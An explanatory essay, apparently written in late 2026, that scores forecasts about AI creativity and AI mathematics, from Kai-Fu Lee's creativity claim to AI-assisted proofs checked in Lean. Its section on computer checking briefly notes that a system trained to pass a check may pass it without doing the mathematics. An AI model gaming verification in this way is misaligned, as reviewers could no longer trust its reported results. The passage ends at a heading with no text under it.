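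Lee was more definite in a 2022 interview on the podcast *Tools and Weapons*. The host, Brad Smith of Microsoft, read the sentence aloud and asked for his reasons. Lee defined creativity as the ability to think across domains, strategically and analytically, and to come up with "out of the box" ideas or solutions. He said AI could not do this because it needs an objective function, a quantity that a person tells it to maximize or minimize, such as the minutes people spend on a website. He expected AI to "likely still struggle and certainly not be done with in 20 years". If "likely" means 75%, the forecast that AI will still struggle would get a Brier score of 0.56 if wrong. "Certainly" means 100%, so the forecast that AI will not have fully achieved creativity would score 1 if wrong.

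Lee was not generally pessimistic about AI. In 2017 he predicted that it could automate half of all jobs within ten years. In *We Are Here To Create* (2018), he said that AI could not create, but gave no deadline, and suggested that creativity is "perhaps what makes us human". The year 2041 probably comes from the book's premise of looking twenty years ahead, not from an estimate of when machines would become creative.

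He also seems to have had a high standard in mind. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from the book, Lee (2021) expects AI and robots to take over the design and marketing of most goods within twenty years, and AI to design houses. But he still expects humans to contribute "creativity, strategy, and passion". A machine that designed most new products would be creative by psychology's standard definition, so Lee evidently meant something more, but he never stated what would count.

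The status of his forecast therefore depends on how one reads it:

| What "AI lacks creativity" could mean | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI makes nothing that is both new and useful | Refuted, arguably before Lee wrote it |
| AI is less creative than the average person | Probably refuted for short pieces of writing and lists of ideas |
| AI is less creative than the best people | Pending |
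| AI does not choose its own goals or start new fields | Pending, with no agreed test |

### What Lee has said since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after Lee's book came out. In 2018 Lee wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks better than a person, was decades away. In 2023 he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it". He also described AI as "able to come up with things that we didn't know before". This description is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot create, though he was warning about new weapons and misinformation when he said this, not revising his forecast.

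Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said more directly that creativity "has been easier for AI than people thought" (quoted in Jones, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, October 2023).

In an interview at The Economic Club of New York (2024), Lee said that *AI 2041* had predicted generative AI but not how soon it would come. He had thought that five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed, and had found it "inconceivable" that a program could reach general intelligence by learning to predict the next word.

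In the same talk he undermined one of his reasons for the forecast. In 2021 he had said AI lacked, among other things, the ability to think across domains. Now he explained that older AI needed retraining for every domain, whereas generative AI learns from all the text in the world at once. He did not return to the claim about creativity, but he told the audience about a Chinese games company that had gone from 1,300 staff to 800 in a month by using AI to generate all its images. "They replaced the graphic artists," he said. The story is second-hand and the company is unnamed, but it fits badly with his advice in 2021 that AI tools would amplify people in creative jobs.

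Lee has also stopped including analysis in the list. Shortly after the book came out, he put "creativity, strategic thinking, and analysis" together as work AI cannot do, in a summary for Next Big Idea Club's *AI 2041*. By 2026 he was telling audiences that AI was the "left brain", often better than people at analysis and logic, and that humans were the "right brain", with taste, empathy and vision. This account comes from Techsauce's *The first AI Native from Dr. Kai-Fu Lee* (2026). (The two halves of the brain are a figure of speech here. Creative thinking uses both.)

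Reports differ on how strongly Lee now holds the forecast. Techsauce's summary ends with the claim that genuine creativity "will always belong to people". According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he said at a Peking University book launch in August 2026 that AI has no right brain, and that AI models could never have produced the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT on their own. A Chinese-language report of the same event, 东方财富网's *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI does "not yet" have a right brain. His reason for saying AI could not have produced those inventions was that no data suggested they were worth trying.

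Lee himself had thought the idea behind ChatGPT could not work, which supports his point that the existing evidence did not lead people there. But inventing the iPhone is a far higher standard than thinking out of the box, and almost no human meets it. Large teams with a great deal of money built all three of his examples, so the fact that no AI has done the same "on its own" is weak evidence that AI lacks creativity, since it also lacks a company's staff and money.

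His argument about goals has a similar problem, since people call an illustrator creative even when a client sets the goal. Lee could reply that in science and business, the hardest part is often finding a problem worth solving. That is true, but his forecast would then cover only one kind of creativity. The experiments people usually cite for or against AI creativity mostly don't test that kind, because they give the machine its task.

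### Tests of divergent thinking

Divergent thinking means producing many different ideas from an open prompt. In the best-known test, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. A newer one, the Divergent Association Task, is quicker and needs no human judges:

1. The person names ten nouns that are as different from each other in meaning as possible.
2. A program takes the first seven valid words and looks up the position of each in a space it has built from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts are close together.
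3. The program measures the distance between the words in each of the 21 possible pairs, takes the average and multiplies it by 100.

The score is the average distance between the two words in each of the 21 pairs, multiplied by 100. "Cat" and "dog" add little to it compared with "cat" and "parliament".

In *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several language models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4, the best of the models, scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the people had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. In 2023, Koivisto and Grassini had compared chatbots with 256 people on the unusual-uses test. The chatbots beat the average person, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' ideas. The Croatian news site tportal sums up the large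 studies in the same way in *Umjetna inteligencija još ne može zamijeniti stvarnu ljudsku kreativnost* ("Artificial intelligence still cannot replace real human creativity").

The comparison with the top half of people is slightly biased against the models. Some people do well on a short test partly by luck, so picking the highest scorers also picks the lucky ones, and nobody picks the model's best attempts in the same way. The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a paper published in 2026 may describe models that are three years out of date.

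A more basic problem is that a high score may not show creativity in a machine. People who are good at naming unrelated words tend to be somewhat more creative in other ways, but a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well without being creative at all. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's score by increasing its temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. These tests therefore refute the claim that AI cannot come up with unusual ideas on request, but they are weak evidence about strategy or common sense, which Lee included in his definition.

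### Poems and fiction without labels

Poems are closer to what most people mean by creativity. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) had ChatGPT write poems in the style of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They used the first poems it produced instead of picking the best, so the output was close to unaided.

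In their first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one of the poets and five AI-generated imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five poems that readers were least likely to think human were all by real poets. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and on the whole they preferred the AI-generated ones.

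Porter and Machery's result shows that ordinary readers could not tell AI poetry from famous poetry three years after Lee's book came out, and nothing in Lee's forecast suggests that this would happen so soon. It does not show that the 2022 version of ChatGPT wrote better poetry than T. S. Eliot, because most of the readers were not experts. Porter and Machery think that readers liked the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. ChatGPT was also imitating styles that people had invented, which is at most what Margaret Boden calls exploratory creativity.

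Experts judge AI writing more harshly than ordinary readers do. In a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts judged stories on fourteen tests of creativity. Stories by language models passed three to ten times fewer tests than stories by professional writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reported a stronger comparison. Writers trained on master's programmes in creative writing competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. In a blind evaluation, 159 expert and ordinary readers chose between pairs of passages.

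The result depended on how the researchers prepared the model. When they gave a model only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (1 means no preference, and lower values mean a preference for the humans). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of the author it had to imitate, the experts preferred its writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The extra training also removed most of the habits that make AI prose recognisable. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages from the ordinary models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the specially trained ones.

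This is probably the strongest evidence against the view that AI prose is always recognizably second-rate. According to judges who knew the craft, a specially trained model could outdo good young professional writers over a page or so. The model still needed an author to imitate, and a 450-word passage doesn't require sustaining a plot for several hundred pages, as a novel does. Lee defined creativity as new thinking about goals, so he could accept all of these results and keep his forecast, but they make his 2021 statement that AI "cannot create" harder to defend.

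AI did less well with pictures in one recent experiment. According to tportal, a group led from the University of Barcelona concluded in the journal *Advanced Science* that AI's creativity only appears genuine, because it mainly recombines patterns from existing data. The group had people rate images by artists, by people without artistic training, and by an image generator. The artists' images were rated highest and the generator's lowest, though the generator did much better when a person supplied the ideas. These results are useful evidence about what that generator produces unaided. The argument about recombination is weaker, since people recombine ideas too, and Boden counts that as creativity.

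### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

Lee mentioned science as a field where AI would help creative people without replacing them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested part of this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write a project proposal on a given topic. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A program evened out the writing style of all the proposals, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones the system wrote.

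The experts rated the machine's ideas as more novel, at an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. However, the people who wrote the human ideas had little time, and many admitted that they had not submitted their best ones.

An idea can seem exciting until someone tries it and finds its flaws, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. After this drop, the human ideas scored higher on many of these measures.

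This result is better evidence for Lee than the divergent-thinking tests. Someone reading a proposal can only guess how useful the idea will be. The system seems to have been good at producing ideas that sounded original but worse at producing ideas that would work, which is close to Lee's complaint about common sense. But the ideas all came from one 2024 system in one field, and the follow-up had so few projects that a handful of bad ones could affect the result. Mathematics offers an easier test of whether newer systems can produce ideas that work, because a proof is either right or wrong.

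### Variety across many outputs

Si and colleagues also found that their system repeated itself. It generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates. Running the system longer could not solve this problem, though a person who came up with 4,000 ideas on one topic would repeat herself too.

The same thing happens across different models. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Any one of them would pass for a decent metaphor on its own. Most experiments on AI creativity show readers works alone or in pairs, so they can't detect this repetition.

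Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, found that this sameness also appears in stories people write with AI's help. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people judged the results. Access to five ideas still made individual stories about 8% more novel and 9% more useful (meaning suitable for publishing) than those written alone. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained hardly anything.

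The experiment studied people using AI, so it doesn't directly test Lee's forecast that AI itself will lack creativity. It does support his expectation that AI would amplify human creativity, at least for weaker writers. It also suggests how a reader could be right to call one AI story creative and a large set of them dull. Whether the forecast counts as refuted may therefore depend on how many outputs the judges see. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2041 should probably ask for a collection by one system.

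The evidence on variety fits Lee's view, but that could change before 2041. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and safe, familiar answers tend to get good ratings. Developers could choose to reward variety instead. If chatbots give similar answers mainly because of how they are trained now, that similarity is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do in fifteen years.

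### Why a label lowers the ratings

In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some readers that all the poems were by people, told others that all were by AI, and told the rest nothing. Readers who believed the poems were by AI rated them lower, whether a person or AI had written them. David Cope had seen the same reaction to EMI.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report sixteen experiments in which more than 27,000 people rated creative writing with or without a statement that AI had produced it. The statement lowered ratings by about 6% on average. They varied the kind of writing, the description of the AI and the questions they asked, but almost nothing removed the penalty.

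People may mark AI work down for several reasons. Many value effort, and a poem written in two seconds seems to have taken none. Others read a poem as a message from someone who has lived through something, and lose interest when there is no such person. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) found support for both explanations in an experiment with AI-generated images, which they randomly labelled as made by a human or by an AI. People liked the images labelled as human-made more, and thought them more profound and worth more money. Among these images, they most liked those in which they saw effort or a story.

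Tests that rely on human judges therefore measure different things depending on whether the work is labelled. If the judges know the source, a machine has to be somewhat better than a person to get the same score, and a sceptic could go on finding AI uncreative after it had caught up. Blind judging only helps if the judges can't guess the source. The experts in Chakrabarty's experiment often could, because ordinary chatbots have recognizable habits, so some of their preference for human writing may have been distaste for prose they thought was a machine's. Blinding worked in Porter and Machery's study because the readers guessed wrongly.

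A serious argument against blind tests is that part of a poem's value may be that a person meant it, so hiding the author removes something real and not just a prejudice. On this view, AI poems are worth less however good the words are. That may well be right about poems, but then no improvement in AI could refute Lee's forecast. The argument also fits some of his other examples badly, since people wouldn't refuse a new drug just because a machine thought of it.

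### Hinton and the best human artists

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has named the same three human strengths as Lee. NDTV reported in November 2026 that he thinks people still have the advantage in manual dexterity, empathy and creativity at the highest level. "AI is not as skilled as top creative artists yet," he said, though he thought it could very well write a new episode of the crime series *CSI*.

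Hinton's claim differs from Lee's in two ways, though it appears to support Lee's forecast. Hinton sets a higher standard by comparing AI with the very best artists. He grants that AI can write an episode of a successful television series, which takes creativity by any ordinary standard. He also says nothing about 2041. As NDTV points out, his remarks describe AI as it is now and do not guarantee that these skills will stay human. If an AI wrote a novel in 2030 that critics ranked with the best of the century, it would be strong evidence against Lee's forecast, but Hinton's "yet" would still have been right in 2026.

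In an interview with the coaching company Valence, Hinton disputed the more general claim that AI lacks creativity. He thought language models now did better than people on a standard test of creativity, though he noted that many people say the models do routine things while people are creative. He accepts only that the best artists are still ahead.

That narrower claim has reasonable support. The top tenth of people in the study of 100,000 beat every model, and professional artists beat the image generator. But expert judges preferred the specially trained ChatGPT's writing to that of trained writers. Those writers were good, but they were imitating the styles of prizewinners, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine could beat the prizewinners themselves.

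David Cropley, who studies innovation at the University of South Australia, has argued that AI cannot catch up with the best people unless its design changes. In his view language models have a mathematical ceiling somewhere between amateur and professional creativity, as the Bulgarian newspaper Trud reports. The calculation starts from the standard definition, which he turns into a product:

creativity = effectiveness × novelty

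A language model picks likely words. Cropley measures how well a word fits by its probability p, and how new it is by 1 − p. Creativity is then p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. A person has no such trade-off and could in principle score close to 1.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption that likely means effective is doubtful. By Cropley's formula, AlphaGo's one-in-ten-thousand move 37 would have a creativity of about 0.0001, yet it was both surprising and good. AlphaGo found the move by searching ahead, and although it is not a language model, developers can add searching and checking to language models too. The formula also scores one word at a time, but a story made entirely of likely words can have an original plot. Trud quotes another objection, from the publisher Alesha Brown, who doubts that AI is truly creative but considers this a dispute about agency and depth,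 not "iron" mathematical proof.

Cropley's claim covers only current designs, so even if he were right, the ceiling would last until 2041 only if nobody changed those designs in the next fifteen years. That would be strange to assume, since Lee failed to foresee ChatGPT by assuming that AI needed several more breakthroughs.

The philosopher Zappulli makes a stricter claim than any of these in *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*. He draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text, to argue that real creativity is seeing the world in new ways, which requires a living body that can explore it. If so, software will lack creativity in 2041 and every other year, however good its novels are. Lee's argument about goals sometimes comes close to this, but he gave a date, said "likely" and offered his list as career advice. Someone who chose a profession because of that list needs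 to know whether employers will still pay for human ideas in 2041, and they can't learn that from Zappulli's argument.

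## Mathematics: problems expected to resist AI for years

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score than Lee's, and several of them named a particular test.

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems that mathematicians had written for it. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said that the problems should resist AI for several years at least. He gave no probability or exact deadline, but most people would take "several years" to mean at least three, which would run to November 2027.

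Forecasters had already estimated AI's chances on an easier test, winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, had 169 participants, including superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and experts in the subjects concerned. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

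Early in 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, had bet on the same event. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI could play Go like a world champion but was still pretty far from being able to invent Go, or to come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said that human-level AI would have to be capable of "coming up with a breakthrough conjecture", as well as solving one. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes the "Einstein Test" he proposed in February 2026, in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is unusually specific, but these statements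 are not fixed-term forecasts, because "pretty far" is not a number of years.

### Olympiad gold

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. The model solved five of the six problems and missed the hardest. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The Olympiad's own coordinators had marked DeepMind's answers, so the evidence that AI reached gold-medal level does not depend on OpenAI's marking.

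| Forecaster | Chance of AI gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if AI had not won gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

All four scores are far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%, including that of Yudkowsky, who won his bet. He only had to be less wrong than Christiano. (His score could be better than 0.706, since he said "at least" 16%, and Christiano's could be worse than 0.846.)

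They bet for reputation, and Christiano promised Yudkowsky one "bit of epistemic credit" if AI won gold. That amount is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, log₂(16/8) = 1. By the same rule, Christiano would have gained only log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, if AI had not won. Both men thought gold unlikely, so they would have learned little about who was the better forecaster from a year without it.

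*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a betting market page on the question, includes Christiano's explanation of a confusion over the terms. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest, and had given under 4% for the end of 2025 before he looked at real problems and medal cut-offs. OpenAI announced its result only days after the contest, so its model almost certainly satisfied both versions. It would have failed a third version, the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest began. Yudkowsky had objected to that rule in advance as a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

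Christiano had first considered betting on whether AI could solve the hardest problem, but switched to whether it could win gold. Based on the 2025 results, he would have won the original version.

The four Brier scores come from one event, so they are weak evidence about anyone's general skill. But the tournament's other AI forecasts were also too low. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on three benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics, and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Although the experts forecast AI better, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well across all 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from pandemics to nuclear war.

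### FrontierMath

When Tao made his forecast, the best models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath's problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and the best model then solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that strong models score too high on it to be told apart.

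The two Tier 4 scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the older scores were probably too low. But this cannot explain most of the rise. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors that made them impossible to get right, a perfect model would still have scored 58%, not 5%.

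Tier 4 did not exist when Tao spoke, and it is harder than the problems he saw, so the ones he saw almost certainly no longer resist AI either. Because that took 22 months, Tao's forecast has failed unless "several years" can mean less than two.

One reservation about FrontierMath as evidence is that OpenAI paid for much of it and had access to many of the problems. Open problems should raise less concern because nobody has a solution that could leak, but a similar dispute arose over the most famous one.

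### Open problems in autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that follows these equations can break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that such a flow can break down, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The proof concerns a fluid driven by a smooth outside force, which two of the institute's four versions of the problem allow.

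A week earlier, after rumours that someone had solved two of the six unsolved Millennium problems, OpenAI had put an unreleased system to work on all six. Up to 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI says the system solved the Navier-Stokes problem within days, so its researchers had been too pessimistic.

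Other mathematicians had thought this problem was close to being solved. Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed it would be the next of the seven to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster said that OpenAI started only after it received information about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. It is therefore less clear than it first appeared that AI produced the proof unaided.

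By the end of November there were several more results, and outsiders had checked them to very different degrees.

| Result | Who did the work | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | OpenAI's system | Mathematicians believe it is correct, but the paper and the computer-checked proof differ |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | OpenAI's system | Partial; OpenAI has withdrawn three and revised 14 |
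| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (October) | OpenAI's system | Five physicists accept it; a critic denies that it answers the official question |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude | Specialists have certified the computer-checked proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November) | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | None reported |

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge revealed the mismatch in the first row by comparing OpenAI's paper with OpenAI's proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different proof from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If Hansen is right, the problem is still solved,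 but mathematicians who studied the paper were not studying the proof written in Lean.

The same day, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the system succeeded on roughly 9% of them. The failures would be just as useful to a forecaster, because they would show which problems still resist AI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on OpenAI to publish the failures.

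Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, some for faulty proofs and some for lesser problems such as citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but worries about the more than half that lack a Lean proof. If he is right, the collection would still disprove forecasts that AI would produce no original mathematical results, though it contains fewer than 722 of them.

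The Yang–Mills claim is weaker than it sounds. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the Millennium problem asks for a proof that it exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI convened the committee of five physicists who accepted the proof on 10 November, and that they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page written version. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI has not supplied. If he is right, the proof may be correct but still not count as half of a solution to the Millennium problem.

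### What a computer check covers

The Riemann proof has been checked the most thoroughly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of prime numbers to the inputs for which a formula called the zeta function equals zero. He supposed that all these inputs, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the formula that estimates it.

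On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of this in 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. A day later, Lean specialists said they had "full confidence" in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it there.
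2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's version.
4. Every step follows. Several checking programs, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

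The first and third checks matter because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that Alpöge's code addresses the real problem, but these two checks did confirm it. The report seems to be right about the new Navier–Stokes paper, and part of that proof, a numerical certificate, was still unreleased.

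According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute considers a prize only after at least two years have passed since the proof's publication and other mathematicians have generally accepted it. A forecast that resolves on the award of the prize would therefore stay open until late 2028 at the earliest, even if the proof is correct.

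Nobody had systematically run such checks on the 722 manuscripts by mid-November. Around 45% come with some Lean code, but the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that readers should test AI-written code before trusting it. One reason is that a system trained to pass a check may find a way to pass it without doing the mathematics.

### Whether the proofs took intuition

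In mathematics, intuition usually means a sense of which approaches are worth trying. In an interview with Epoch AI, Tao said that AI was bad at learning from failed approaches. He pointed out that mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so models are trained on few of the failed attempts that graduate students learn from. Epoch thought that AI might therefore struggle to develop intuition.

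This is a stronger form of the earlier argument from tacit knowledge, because here the examples themselves are missing. But AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, and in mathematics, Lean could show a system which of its attempts worked, as the final score does in Go.

The amount of work involved looks more like brute force than intuition. OpenAI's system produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes, very roughly the length of a million novels. An impressive volume of work can also contain no new mathematics. Claude agents once wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to check Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved decades earlier. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to do the same, said the result "tells us nothing about mathematics", according to a paraphrase in The Next Web's *The man paid to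 prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Yet quantity alone cannot explain a new proof. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compared Alpöge's achievement to finding the right book in a library of every possible book, an image he borrowed from the mathematician Daniel Litt. Opening books at random would not work, so the system, or the person steering it, has to judge early which lines of argument are promising, much as AlphaGo's networks chose which moves to examine. If intuition is recognition, as Herbert Simon held, this judgment is intuition, though it works alongside an enormous amount of checking.

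For the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied part of that judgement by choosing the approach and steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument, so Claude was not simply carrying out his plan. The proof is good evidence that AI can contribute ideas to first-rate mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the approach alone.

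Tao's opinion of AI has risen too. In September 2024, two months before his forecast, he compared an OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's own forum, reports that by March 2026 he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics.

### Choosing the question

People chose Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as important problems long before any AI worked on them. Hassabis argues that finding such a question is harder than answering it, and none of these proofs refutes that.

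The 722 manuscripts may contain the first evidence to the contrary. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's inquiry. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already pose open questions and answer them. That is still well short of a breakthrough conjecture, because a narrow new question may be unimportant.

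Experts might also need decades to recognise that an AI's conjecture is deep, since mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis for the large body of work they have since built on it.

The Einstein Test avoids that delay, since physicists already know the right answer. But Einstein had published some of the central ideas of general relativity by 1911, so the training data would include part of his solution. Today's models also learn from far more text than is available from before 1911, and any later material that slipped in could give the answer away. Passing would be extraordinary, but failing would only show that a system couldn't do something almost no physicist of the time managed.

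In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao distinguishes the explicit goal of a project, such as proving a theorem, from the implicit goals that people usually achieve along the way, such as understanding. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% sure that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, but said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. Alpöge does not claim to offer those ideas yet, and he expects most of his argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

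Tao divides problem solving into stages, and he said in a 2026 talk that AI was already pretty good at producing and checking proofs (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). He still expects teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", because AI is "really terrible" at some things (quoted in Hvylya). This forecast is vaguer than the one that failed, since it has no deadline and doesn't specify how much the human must contribute.

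Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, has made a more careful forecast about its unsolved half. For the existence proof, OpenAI's system could draw on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, but Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the second half. "At the risk of possibly sounding foolish," he said, "my guess is that it's pretty far off." He too gave no date, but a proof of the second half would show that he was wrong about the groundwork or that AI no longer needed it.

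## The "hundred years" forecast attributed to Bill Gates

Witten certainly made his forecast about Yang–Mills, but it is much less clear whether Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the forecast about programming attributed to him.

In mid-2025, news sites in several languages reported that Gates expected programming to remain a human job for another century. In a typical version, Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans for most things*, programming remains "a 100% human profession" even 100 years from now because AI can't replicate human creativity and judgement. That forecast would run until 2125. Piet Hut predicted that humans would stay ahead at Go for about as long, and his forecast failed after nineteen years.

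### Where the forecast came from

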